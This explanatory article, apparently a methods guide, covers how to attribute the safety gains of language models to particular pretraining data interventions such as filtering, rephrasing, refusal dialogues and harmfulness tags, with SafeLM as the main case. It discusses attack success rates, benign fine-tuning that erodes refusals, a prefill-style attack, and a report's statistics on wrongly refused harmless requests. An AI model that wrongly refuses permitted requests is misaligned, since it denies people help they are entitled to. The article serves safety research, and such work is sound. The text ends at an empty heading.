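# How to find out which pretraining data changes make a language model safer

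## The data interventions and the problem of telling their effects apart

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, developers train the model to make these predictions on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, books and code. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, for example by instruction tuning, which means training on sample requests paired with good answers. Most developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests during post-training. These refusals are often fragile, so some researchers have tried to make models safer by changing the pretraining text. They filter out harmful documents, rewrite them, mark them with tags, or add examples of refusals. Each change of this kind is an intervention.

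Developers usually make several data interventions at once. If the resulting model is safer, its score reflects their combined effect. Some interventions may account for most of the improvement, some may have had no effect, and some may have made the model worse. Rewriting a large corpus takes a lot of computing, so developers have good reason to find out which interventions help.

### What the interventions do to the text

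*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) documents a full set of interventions used to train SafeLM, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The pipeline first gives every document a safety score from 0 to 5, where higher means less safe. The worst content in a document determines its score, so a single sentence proposing to overthrow the government is enough for a 4.

| Score | Typical content | What happens to the text |
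|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe; suitable for children | It stays as it is |
| 1 | Mild profanity, casual mentions of alcohol | A language model rephrases it |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild medical or financial advice without disclaimers | A language model rephrases it |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons or self-harm | A language model rephrases it |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of violence or self-harm | It becomes raw material for refusal dialogues and moral-education articles |
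| 5 | Violent threats, hate speech, instructions for illegal acts | It becomes raw material for refusal dialogues and moral-education articles |

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web text. To cover the whole corpus, the researchers used two cheaper classifiers and took the higher of their two scores. Taking the higher score catches more unsafe text, but it also causes false alarms on documents that GPT-4o-mini had rated 0.

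Filtering, the simplest intervention, keeps text with a score of 0 and drops the rest. The dropped text includes some harmless text that was wrongly given a nonzero score.

The rephrasing step uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to rewrite documents with scores of 1 to 3. The instructions are to keep the ideas, explain why the sensitive ones are sensitive, and make every sentence safe when read alone. The pipeline picks a format at random, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child, usually aimed at middle-school students. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. Rephrasing therefore changes a text's genre and reading level as well as its safety.

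Refusal dialogues come from documents with scores of 4 and 5. A language model turns the harmful content into a user's request and writes a reply in which an assistant declines, explains the problem and, where appropriate, offers an alternative. The pipeline then replaces the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and roles, such as student and teacher. Llama 3.1 8B converts the dialogues into moral-education articles, which are third-person web articles about the ethical principle at stake. A developer can train on the articles without the dialogues, but has to generate the dialogues first.

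### The harmfulness tag and SafeBeam

Tagging leaves unsafe text in the corpus and marks it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token, whose name means "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in each unsafe segment, at a rate of 5% of the segment's length. An unsafe 1,000-token passage gets about 50 tags, and safe text gets none. They also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the safest model. A corpus filtered down to text with a score of 0 has nothing to tag, so tagging can't be combined with filtering that strict.

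The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so after training, the probability it gives the tag can serve as a running estimate of how unsafe the current text is. The estimate may be rough. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Safe Data* that random placement puts some tags before the harmful words they are meant to mark.

SafeBeam is the decoding method, meaning the procedure for choosing output tokens, that makes use of this estimate. It modifies beam search, which keeps several partial continuations (beams) alive at once. At each step SafeBeam does the following:

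1. Extend every beam by each of its most likely next tokens, which gives a pool of candidates.
2. For each candidate, look one token ahead and compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
4. Among the rest, keep the candidates that are most likely as text, and repeat.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, ran SafeBeam with 10 beams for up to 256 tokens. The cut in step 3 is relative, so it always removes half the candidates and keeps the rest, even when all of them are harmless or all are dangerous. SafeBeam can only choose among continuations to which the model already assigns high probability.

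SafeBeam is not part of the pretraining data, but it needs the tag to work, so a score for "the tagged model with SafeBeam" measures their combined effect.

### Attack success rate and benign fine-tuning

Researchers usually measure a model's safety by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests it complies with. Maini and colleagues used an automated judge to assess each response, and instructed it not to count vague or very short answers as compliance.

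They took their main measurements after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, in this case the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They did this because all their models had an ASR near zero straight after safety instruction tuning, which was too low to show differences between them. After the mathematics training, the ASR of the conventionally pretrained model nearly quadrupled, while that of the safety-pretrained model rose only a little.

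The harm from benign fine-tuning depends on the model. *DataShield* (2026), a study of harmless-looking data that erodes safety, reports that fine-tuning on the general-purpose Alpaca dataset badly damaged the safety of Qwen2.5 but caused no obvious drop in Llama 3's. An attack success rate measured after benign fine-tuning therefore means little without the names of the model and the dataset.

For the whole package of interventions, Maini and colleagues report a fall in ASR from 38.8% to 8.4%, along with a stepwise breakdown.

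### The causal question

To find out how applying any one intervention would change the ASR, a developer needs to compare two models that differ only in that intervention. Both need the same architecture, amount of training, remaining data, post-training, decoding and tests.

Li and colleagues made one comparison that comes close to this standard and one that falls well short. Their intervention inserts a short safety verdict, which they call a reflection, after every segment of pretraining text. Their model resisted attacks far better than SafeLM did, but the gap cannot be credited to the reflections because SafeLM also had a different pretraining corpus and different post-training. They also compared a model trained with reflections in both pretraining and post-training with one that had them in post-training only, so the main difference was the pretraining text. Adding reflections to pretraining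 raised the share of unsafe responses that the model recognised as unsafe from 80.35% to 91.22%. Precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct, fell from 97.75% to 94.89%. This comparison measured the effect only in models that also had reflections in post-training. In a model without them, the effect could be larger, smaller or absent.

Statisticians who design experiments have a vocabulary for these matters:

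- A *factor* is something the experimenter varies, and its *levels* are the settings it takes. Refusal data can be a factor with the levels off and on. One combination of levels, such as refusal data on and tags off, is a *configuration*.
- A *main effect* is the average change in the outcome when one factor is switched on, taken over the settings of the others. If refusal data cuts ASR by 10 points without rephrasing and by 6 points with it, its main effect is a cut of 8 points.
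- An *interaction* is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on another's setting. In the same example, refusal data does 4 points less good when rephrasing is already there.
- *Confounding* means that two differences between models always occur together, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. If every model with refusal data also trained for longer, the benefit could come from either.

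The effects of separate interventions are hard to tell apart in SafeLM and related models. According to Li and colleagues, tagging is substantially less effective without SafeBeam, the special decoding method. Maini and colleagues also changed post-training for the models that had tags in pretraining. They included a small share of tagged examples in those models' instruction tuning, to preserve the tag's meaning, but not in that of the other models. This was a sensible way to build a good model, but a comparison between tagged and untagged models then includes both changes.

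A study designed to vary only one thing can still be confounded. Sam and colleagues held the interventions fixed and varied only whether they began at the start of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of its 600 billion tokens. But a model whose interventions start later also sees less refusal and rephrased data in total. The researchers acknowledge this, and reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of such data. That rules out the explanation that more is always better, but a middling amount could still be best, and timing itself could matter little.

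### Two checkpoints that differ in three ways

A single comparison settles little, as a toy example shows. Suppose a developer has two checkpoints, or saved models, that differ only in their pretraining. Checkpoint A had ordinary pretraining and has an ASR of 40%. Checkpoint B had filtering, refusal data and tags, and has an ASR of 16%.

Let F, R and T stand for the change in ASR that filtering, refusal data and tags would each produce alone. Let FR, FT and RT stand for the extra change when two of them are present together, and FRT for any further change when all three are. Then the two checkpoints give the developer one equation:

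F + R + T + FR + FT + RT + FRT = −24 points

With seven unknowns, endlessly many solutions fit. Here are four, with the ASR that each one predicts if the developer removes the filter from B's recipe:

| Explanation | F | R | T | FR | ASR without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal data does everything | 0 | −24 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| All three help equally | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 24% |
| Filtering hurts and the others make up for it | +6 | −20 | −10 | 0 | 10% |
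| Filtering works only alongside refusal data | 0 | −4 | 0 | −20 | 36% |

All four match the two observed scores exactly, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the filter. Maini and colleagues observed something like the third row when training on score-0 text alone raised ASR by five points compared with raw data.

Testing the two checkpoints on ten thousand more harmful requests would measure the 24-point gap more precisely, but it would not show how much each of the three interventions contributed. That would require results from the other six configurations, such as refusal data without filtering or tags, which nobody in this example has trained.

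### How developers combine safety measures

Published models tend to resemble checkpoint B. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering personal and other sensitive information out of the training data and applying further safety measures during training. It reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety. This comparison cannot show what the filter contributed, because a new generation of models differs from the last in far more than its data filter.

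The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail. It describes Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual and other unsuitable content, and personal information from the pretraining data. In post-training, it trained a separate "teacher" model for safety and alignment, first on worked examples of reasoning about safety and then with reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It then merged this teacher with one trained for coding and other agentic work. In Reflection's own conversational tests, the finished Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

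Reflection ran ablations, which are experiments that add or remove one component to see what changes. It required every change to the pretraining recipe, including the data mixture, to pass a trial on a series of smaller models. But the main criterion was compute efficiency, meaning how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same prediction error. A change also could not harm training stability or results on other evaluations. A safety filter could pass such a trial without anyone learning how it affects refusals.

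Reflection also ran its safety tests at intermediate steps of post-training. Relative to the model after supervised training, reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging the teachers then lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. Reflection applied these stages in sequence to a single pretrained model. Its account of Beam's safety training includes no safety result for a model pretrained without the filter.

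The same account does contain one controlled comparison, but in it Reflection varied the size of the safety teacher and kept the training data and recipe fixed. The teacher with 501 billion parameters wrongly refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests than the one with 100 billion, and its pass rate on harmful requests was 3.1% lower.

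## Auditing checkpoints that already exist

A developer who wants to know which interventions work may not have to train anything at first. They can answer some questions with models that other people have already trained, and can find out which questions by comparing the models' recipes line by line. SafeLM is a good example because its developers published a sequence of attack success rates and released many of the models they tested.

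### The step-by-step results

Maini and colleagues began with a model pretrained on raw data, then changed the data one step at a time and measured each model's ASR after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. Even the raw data was cleaner than the open web, because its main web source was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages chosen for their educational value.

| Pretraining data | ASR | Change in points | Log-odds | Change in log-odds |
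|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | | −0.46 | |
| Score-0 text only | 43.8% | +5.0 | −0.25 | +0.21 |
| + rephrased text | 33.6% | −10.2 | −0.68 | −0.43 |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 | −1.09 | −0.41 |
| + moral-education articles | 20.0% | −5.1 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| + tags | 8.4% | −11.6 | −2.39 | −1.00 |

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are useful because an ASR can't fall below zero. A five-point cut is modest at 40% but halves the rate at 10%, and log-odds give the cut at 10% more weight.

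The first step, filtering, raised the ASR. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe patterns and so not learning how to respond to them. That may be right, but the comparison shows only a five-point rise between two models. Sam and colleagues later found that, under ordinary decoding, safe-only pretraining produced the least safe base model of the four schedules they tried. None of those schedules used raw data, though, so the result supports adding rephrased text and refusals to a filtered corpus, but it is not evidence that filtering a raw corpus does harm.

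The measured benefit of rephrasing depends on the baseline. Maini and colleagues found that rephrasing cut the ASR by 10.2 points compared with the filtered model, which is the relevant baseline for a developer who would otherwise delete the unsafe documents. If the developer would otherwise leave them alone, the relevant baseline is the raw-data model, and filtering and rephrasing together cut the ASR by only 5.2 points compared with that model.

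Maini and colleagues write that moral education "brings the largest gain". By their own figures, it brings the smallest gain of the three additions, at 5.1 points against 10.2 for rephrasing and 8.5 for refusals. Log-odds give the same ranking. Proportions also put moral education last, though they reverse the other two: it removed 20% of the remaining attacks, rephrasing 23% and refusals 25%. The model with moral education has the lowest ASR of the first five models, but it was the last of the five, so any final addition that helped at all would have produced the lowest rate.

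The capability results are coarser because Maini and colleagues report the addition of refusals and moral education as a single step. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks hardly changed, at 42.8% with raw data, 42.7% after filtering, 43.5% with rephrasing and 42.9% after the combined step. Accuracy on the GSM8K problems fell from 7.7% to 4.7% at the combined step, but these figures can't show which of the two additions was responsible, or whether the drop was chance.

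### Why each step's credit depends on the order

Each change in the table is the effect of adding one thing to everything above it. The 5.1-point improvement from moral education was measured in a model whose training data already included refusal dialogues. Since the moral education articles are rewritten versions of those dialogues, the two may teach much the same lesson, in which case whichever was added first would show most of the improvement.

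To see how much this could matter, suppose that Maini and colleagues had added the articles first. The sequence would still start at 33.6% and end at 20.0%, a total cut of 13.6 points. The division of those points would depend on a model that is not in the sequence, one with the articles and no dialogues. Here are three ASRs that it might have had:

| ASR with articles but no dialogues | Credit to the articles, added first | Credit to the dialogues, added second |
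|---|---|---|
| 23.0% | −10.6 | −3.0 |
| 28.5% | −5.1 | −8.5 |
| 31.0% | −2.6 | −11.0 |

The order makes no difference only in the middle row. In the top row, the articles have a much stronger effect than the dialogues, and the two effects overlap heavily. In the bottom row, the articles have little effect without the dialogues. All three rows fit the published rates exactly, so moral education could still be the best single addition to a filtered and rephrased corpus, even though the claim about the largest gain is wrong as a description of the steps.

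The same goes for every other step. Rephrasing, refusals and moral education can be added after filtering in six orders. Together, these orders pass through eight configurations, and the published sequence covers four of them. Shapley values average an intervention's credit over every possible order, so calculating them requires the other four configurations as well.

### What changes along with the tags

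The step from 20.0% to 8.4% is the largest on either scale and the hardest to interpret, because the two rates probably come from different decoding methods. Maini and colleagues compare standard pretraining, safety pretraining, and safety pretraining with SafeBeam decoding at each stage of training. After benign fine-tuning, the ASRs are 38.8%, 23.0% and 8.3%, respectively. The headline figure, given as 8.4% in the abstract and 8.3% in the introduction, therefore comes from the variant with SafeBeam.

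SafeBeam needs the tag, so the untagged models presumably used ordinary decoding. Sam and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, describe this decoding as top-k sampling with k = 10, in which the model picks at random among its ten most likely next tokens. They average the results over five samples and state that their settings match those of the original SafeLM evaluation.

If the 23.0% belongs to the tagged model, which is the natural reading, the last step splits into two parts:

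- Adding the tags under ordinary decoding moved the ASR from 20.0% to 23.0%, a slight rise that could easily be chance.
- Switching to SafeBeam then cut it by 14.7 points.

On this reading, the tags help only with SafeBeam, much as Li and colleagues judged. This matters for open-weight models because whoever downloads the model chooses the decoding method. Unlike top-k sampling, SafeBeam both searches for high-probability text and avoids the tag. Either difference could affect the ASR, so it would also help to know how an untagged model scores with plain beam search.

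The decoding method can also change which data recipe looks best. Sam and colleagues found that starting interventions at the beginning of pretraining produced the safest models under SafeBeam, but that starting after 20% or 60% of the tokens often did better under top-k sampling.

At least three other things may have changed when the tags came in.

The first is instruction tuning. Only the models pretrained with tags were instruction-tuned on tagged completions, which came from 10% of the safety dataset WildGuardMix. In the SafeLM results, a model with standard pretraining and tags only in instruction tuning had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 30% after benign fine-tuning, compared with 38.8% for the standard model without tags. Tagged completions, perhaps helped by SafeBeam, may therefore lower ASR by around nine points even when the pretraining data has no tags.

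Maini and colleagues compare that 30% with the 8% for the model with tags in pretraining, and conclude that tags have to be added during pretraining. But 8% is the rate for the full recipe. If they used the full-recipe model, it also had filtering, rephrasing, refusals and moral education, none of which the 30% model had.

The corpus may have changed too. Strict filtering leaves no unsafe documents to tag, so the tagged recipes must either bring some back or put the tags into rewritten ones. Sam and colleagues refer to "metadata-annotated unsafe data", which suggests that they brought unsafe documents back. If so, the tag step also partly undoes the filtering.

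Finally, picking the safest of three tagging rates on the same test used to evaluate them makes tagging look slightly more effective than it is. Maini and colleagues describe no such choice for the other steps.

### Six checkpoints as zeros and ones

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, list the exact names of six released SafeLM checkpoints. They found that recipes combining several interventions held up best. To find out what the six can separate, write each as a row of zeros and ones:

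| Model | Filter | Rephrasing | Refusals | Tags | Label in the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | v4 |
| M2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | v4 |
| M3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | v4 |
| M4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | v4 |
| M5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | v4 |
| M6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | v9 |

The last four rows are more useful than the published sequence. M3 to M6 all have filtering and rephrasing, and they cover every combination of refusals and tags, which makes them a two-by-two comparison. The effect of refusals is M4 − M3 without tags and M6 − M5 with them. The difference between those two effects is the interaction of refusals and tags.

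Four interventions with two settings each make sixteen configurations, and ten of them are missing here. To see the problem this causes, we can write out the effects using the letters from the earlier toy example (F for filtering, R for refusal data, T for tags, and combinations of letters for interactions), plus P for rephrasing.

| What the models give | Calculation | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
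| Starting ASR | M1 | The ASR with no intervention |
| Filtering a raw corpus | M2 − M1 | F |
| Rephrasing, after filtering | M3 − M2 | P + FP |
| Refusals, after filtering and rephrasing | M4 − M3 | R + FR + PR + FPR |
| Tags, after filtering and rephrasing | M5 − M3 | T + FT + PT + FPT |
| Interaction of refusals and tags, after filtering and rephrasing | M6 − M5 − M4 + M3 | RT + FRT + PRT + FPRT |

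The right-hand column contains sixteen unknowns, but the six models determine only six sums of them. Only the starting ASR and the effect of filtering can be calculated individually. The models can't separate P from FP, so they can't show what rephrased text would do in a corpus that kept its unsafe originals. It is also impossible to calculate a main effect for any of the four interventions, because each is an average that includes the missing configurations.

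One of the missing configurations, raw data plus refusals, is of practical interest because a developer who could get most of the benefit that way would not have to rewrite web text. locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, the SafeLM group's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 14.8 million entries in the rephrased dataset and only 1.65 million in the refusal dataset. M4 − M3 may be a poor guide to the effect of those 1.65 million dialogues when added to raw data.

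Estimating six quantities from six models also leaves no data over for estimating noise. The six estimates reproduce the six ASRs exactly, including any random error. Assuming that refusals and tags do not interact would free one quantity to estimate noise, but a real interaction would then look like noise. Noise is largest in the estimate of the interaction. If each model's ASR has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and the interaction, which uses four models, has one of 6.

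The table has no column for moral education. The names of M4 and M6 include refusals but not moral education, yet Maini and colleagues say their tagging experiments included it, so the names are probably incomplete. M4 might therefore be the model with an ASR of 25.1% or the one with 20.0%.

This is enough to change a conclusion. Under ordinary decoding, M3 is at 33.6% and M6 is at 23.0%. If someone tested M5 and got 34%, the interaction would be −2.5 points with M4 at 25.1%, meaning that refusals and tags reinforce each other, but +2.6 points with M4 at 20.0%, meaning that they interfere with each other.

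### A second difference in the full model

The names also suggest a difference in post-training. Five of the six begin with `mix_ift_v4`, where "ift" presumably stands for instruction fine-tuning. M6's name begins with `mix_ift_v9` and ends with `metamix3p-1k-0`, so M6 seems to have used a later version of the instruction-tuning mixture, with tagged examples making up 3%. This could still be consistent with the published 10%, since a tenth of one dataset might be about 3% of the whole mixture.

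If so, M6 − M5 combines the effect of refusals in a tagged model with the effect of the change in mixture. The change in mixture also affects the interaction estimate. M5 was pretrained with tags but is labeled v4, so it may not have been trained on the tagged completions meant to preserve the tag's meaning. In that case, a high ASR for M5 would be weak evidence about the effect of tags in pretraining.

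The model that most people would download as SafeLM may not be the one with the 8.4% ASR. The cards for the main base and instruction-tuned models, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B* and *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, both give an internal model name that includes rephrasing, refusals and moral education but not tags. Both cards also list the optimizer, the learning rate, the 600-billion-token budget and a single random seed, 42, but neither describes an instruction-tuning mixture.

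Other released models can repair part of the damage. The page from locuslab counts 180 models, and among the names are these:

- A v9 model with filtering, rephrasing and tags but no refusals. This is a better partner for M6 than M5 is. Comparing it with M5 also gives a direct estimate of what the change of mixture does to a tagged model.
- A model with raw data and tags. Neither filtering nor rephrasing appears in its name, so it could help to separate T from the terms that go with it in M5 − M3.
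- A v9 model like M6 with `10p` in place of `5p`, apparently from the trial of tagging rates.

An upload log on Hugging Face also lists a model pretrained on filtered, untagged data, with `metamix3p` in its name. The name suggests that tagged examples were used only in its instruction tuning. If so, the model could help show what those examples do without tags in pretraining.

All of this depends on reading file names, and a label such as v9 may cover undocumented changes. It is safer to go back to the base models, where available, and fine-tune them all again in the same way. Sam and colleagues pretrained each model on 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six to seven days, or roughly 4,600 to 5,400 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning each one took about four hours on four H100s, or about 16 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning six models would therefore take about 2% of the GPU-hours needed to pretrain one.

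### An audit procedure

The following steps work for any set of checkpoints.

1. List every model available, including those that the accompanying paper leaves out. Give each one a row.
2. Make a column for everything that differs between any two models. Besides the data interventions, this means the number of training tokens, the random seed, the instruction-tuning mixture, any later fine-tuning, the decoding method and the safety test. Mark entries that rest only on a file name.
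3. Test doubtful entries where possible. For example, a model trained with tags should give the tag a much higher probability after unsafe text than after safe text.
4. Look for columns that always change together. Treat them as one intervention and name it accordingly, such as "tags plus tagged instruction tuning".
5. Remove the differences that are cheap to remove. Fine-tune the base models again with one mixture, and run every model with the same decoding method, prompts and judge. If a method works only for some models, report their results both with and without it.
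6. Find the pairs of models that now differ in a single column. Each pair gives one effect, and the report of it should include the settings that the two models share: "refusals cut ASR by 8.5 points in a filtered and rephrased corpus".
7. Find the sets of four that cover all combinations of two columns. Each set gives one interaction, again for the settings that all four share.
8. Count the models, then subtract the number of separate quantities estimated from them. If nothing remains, the set contains no estimate of run-to-run noise, and small differences need a repeat run before anyone acts on them.
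9. Write down the configurations that would answer the remaining questions. These are the candidates for new training runs.

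## Defining the interventions so that each can be varied alone

New training runs can supply the configurations that the released checkpoints lack, but only if each label has one meaning. The label "with filtering" does not specify what text replaced the removed documents, how strict the filter was, when filtering began or how the developer trained the model afterwards. Any of these can change the attack success rate, so a developer should decide them before training.

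### What takes the place of removed text

Suppose a filter removes a tenth of a 500-billion-token corpus. The developer can train on the remaining 450 billion tokens or replace the 50 billion that were removed. Either choice adds a second difference between the filtered and unfiltered models, which is fewer training tokens in the first case and the replacement text in the second.

| What the developer does | What stays equal | What else changes |
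|---|---|---|
| Stops early | Passes over the remaining text | Less training overall |
| Repeats some of the remaining text | Total tokens | Fewer unique tokens |
| Draws new text from a larger pool | Number of documents | Harmless documents that only the filtered model sees |
| Substitutes related documents that pass the filter | Total tokens and the rough mix of topics | Which documents cover the topic |
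| Keeps the documents but doesn't train on them | Every batch and its order | Fewer tokens to learn from |

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used two of these methods. It pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters to test whether filtering could keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone build a weapon. The keyword filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, and some of the rest were repeated so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. If a filter removes a fraction f of a corpus, matching the original number of tokens takes 1/(1 − f) passes over what remains, which is about 1.09 passes here if the removed documents were of average length. That much repetition probably matters little. Removing 40% would take 1.67 passes, and repetition might then have effects of its own.

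For one model, O'Brien and colleagues used a more precise filter in midtraining, the late stage of training on higher-quality data. They replaced the removed documents with ones that contained the forbidden keywords but that a second classifier had cleared, so that the model would still be trained on about as much science. Without that step, a model might do badly on dangerous biology because it had been trained on less biology of any kind.

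The last row of the table comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). All the models processed the same batches in the same order, including the harmful documents, but the filtered model's loss (the prediction error that training reduces) excluded the tokens in those documents. The paper describes the runs as exactly token-matched. They do match in tokens processed, but the filtered model learned from about 5.5% fewer tokens.

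No method removes every difference, so the best check is to train another model on data in which the same amount of text has been removed at random and replaced in the same way. If its ASR changes as much as the filtered model's, the content of the removed documents was not the cause.

Adding refusal dialogues within a fixed token budget displaces other text, and the developer has to specify which text. Taking an equal share from every other source is a reasonable default. Adding the dialogues on top of the budget would confound their effect with that of longer training. When the added text is synthetic, the number of unique tokens can overstate how much new information it contains. A corpus with both a web page and its rephrased version has more unique tokens, but it presents many of the same facts twice.

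### A treatment for each score band

It is tempting to treat SafeLM's interventions as five switches: filtering, rephrasing, refusal dialogues, moral-education articles and tags. Five switches have 32 combinations, but half of these are faulty:

- In eight, strict filtering and tags are both on, and there is no unsafe text to tag.
- In another eight, rephrasing is on and filtering is off. Such a label doesn't say whether the rephrased documents replace the originals or join them.

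The interventions also act on different text. In SafeLM, rephrasing applies to documents with scores of 1 to 3 and refusals to those with scores of 4 and 5, so comparing the two confounds the technique with both the severity and the quantity of the source text. When Minder and colleagues ran a classifier from the SafeLM project over Dolma 3, a large corpus made mostly of web text, 77.4% of documents scored 0, 20.6% scored 1 to 3 and only 2.0% scored 4 or 5.

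It is clearer to choose a treatment for each band of scores. This table marks which choices make sense:

| Treatment | Score 0 | Scores 1–3 | Scores 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Always | Possible | Possible |
| Drop | Meaningless: little of the corpus would remain | Possible | Possible |
| Keep and tag | Meaningless: the tag would no longer mark unsafe text | Possible | Possible |
| Rephrase | Only as a control | Possible | Possible, though not part of SafeLM |
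| Turn into refusal dialogues | Impossible: there is no harmful request to refuse | Doubtful: much of the text is mild | Possible |

Tagging a rephrased document also makes no sense, because the rewriting is supposed to have made it safe. Some settings apply only when another is in use. For example, a tagging rate and SafeBeam both require tags.

Dialogues and articles are new text, so the choice to add them is separate from what happens to the originals. For example, a developer can turn a violent forum post into a refusal dialogue and then either delete the post or keep it. This gives three factors: the treatment of documents scored 1 to 3 (keep, tag, drop or rephrase), the treatment of documents scored 4 or 5 (keep, tag or drop), and the derived text added (none, dialogues, articles or both). A developer doesn't need to train models on all 48 possible combinations. Other added text, such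 as the documents about well-behaved AI that some researchers have combined with filtering, would be a fourth factor.

Here are SafeLM's first five steps in this form, followed by some configurations that would fill gaps:

| Configuration | Scores 1–3 | Scores 4–5 | Derived text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Keep | Keep | None |
| Score-0 text only | Drop | Drop | None |
| + rephrased text | Rephrase | Drop | None |
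| + refusal dialogues | Rephrase | Drop | Dialogues |
| + moral-education articles | Rephrase | Drop | Both |
| *New:* filter only the worst text | Keep | Drop | None |
| *New:* refusals without rewriting | Keep | Keep | Dialogues |
| *New:* worst text back, untagged | Rephrase | Keep | Both |
| *New:* worst text back, tagged | Rephrase | Keep and tag | Both |

The filtering step changes two bands at once, so the five-point rise in ASR that followed could come from losing either the mild text, which is far more plentiful, or the severe text. The sixth row would help to tell which. The last two rows differ only in the tags. Without the untagged row, a developer who brings unsafe documents back to tag them can't separate the effect of the tags from the effect of the documents.

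The accuracy of the bands depends on the classifier that scores the documents. Minder and colleagues had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore 975 of the documents that had scored 5. It gave the same score to 2.7% of them and a score of 0 or 1 to 61%. Typical errors were domain-registration records, search-engine spam, chemical safety sheets and source code. It also gave a lower score to 98% of the documents that had scored 4. The SafeLM pipeline combined two classifiers and used a different corpus, so its error rates will differ. Even so, removing the worst-scoring text may mostly remove odd but harmless text, so a developer should rescore a sample from each band before paying for any training.

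Li and colleagues avoid the tag's dependence on unsafe text by labeling every segment as safe or unsafe. These labels can be combined with any treatment, though in a fully filtered corpus nearly all of them would be "safe" and the model would learn little from them. Li and colleagues also insert a marker that ends the text after each unsafe label, so that the model learns to stop. A developer who wants to know whether the labels work without the marker has to vary the two separately.

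Li and colleagues also tested treatments of a single category of text, using models with 135 million parameters and a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. The only harmful statements were those naming a drug that would cause a given injury. The researchers either dropped these statements or rewrote them with a warning, and kept the rest of the data. When they dropped the statements, an attack that writes the first words of the model's reply succeeded 30.6% of the time, and the attack success rate after benign fine-tuning was 43.2%. When they rewrote the statements, these rates were 43.0% and 62.0%.

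Rewriting text therefore did worse than dropping it, whereas in SafeLM the model trained with rephrased text was safer than the one trained on score-0 text alone. One likely reason is that a warning about a drug still identifies the drug. If so, whether it is better to rewrite or drop a text depends on whether its facts or its attitude make it dangerous.

How broadly the category was defined mattered even more. When Li and colleagues also removed all other statements that mentioned an injury, such as a drug's side effects, both attacks almost always failed, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

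### How much of each intervention

A filter with an adjustable threshold lets researchers test the effect of removing different amounts of data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used one at Anthropic to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and they removed every document that scored above a threshold, so lowering the threshold removed more text. They pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples. The token counts could still differ a little if the examples vary in length.

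Harmful knowledge was measured with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. With the filter threshold at 0.939, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or a third. Tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and harmless natural science showed no significant drop. These results only cover what the model knows. It might still answer harmful requests as readily as before.

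Chen and colleagues plotted harmful knowledge against each useful ability at several thresholds. This is much more informative than testing one filtered model, because a real effect should usually grow as more data is removed, while chance differences between runs should follow no pattern. Mathematics results rose at some thresholds and fell at others, which looks like noise. However, a stricter threshold changes the kind of text removed as well as the amount, because the classifier rated the extra documents less harmful. They also selected the 0.939 setting from several, so its trade-off between removing harmful knowledge and keeping useful abilities may look slightly better than it would in a repeat run.

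The dose also depends on the classifier. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best at sorting synthetic test documents, but when Chen and colleagues added it to their chosen classifier as a second step, the filtered model did slightly better on the harmful questions than the unfiltered one. They suggest this is because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. "Drop documents above 0.939 on this classifier" is therefore a more useful name for a level than "filtering on".

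For added text, the dose is the number of tokens. A developer could use all the text that a band yields to test whether the whole intervention is worth having, but rephrasing would then have a far larger dose than refusals. To compare the two techniques, the developer should give each the same number of tokens, preferably at two or three doses in case the effect of one levels off early.

### When the intervention starts

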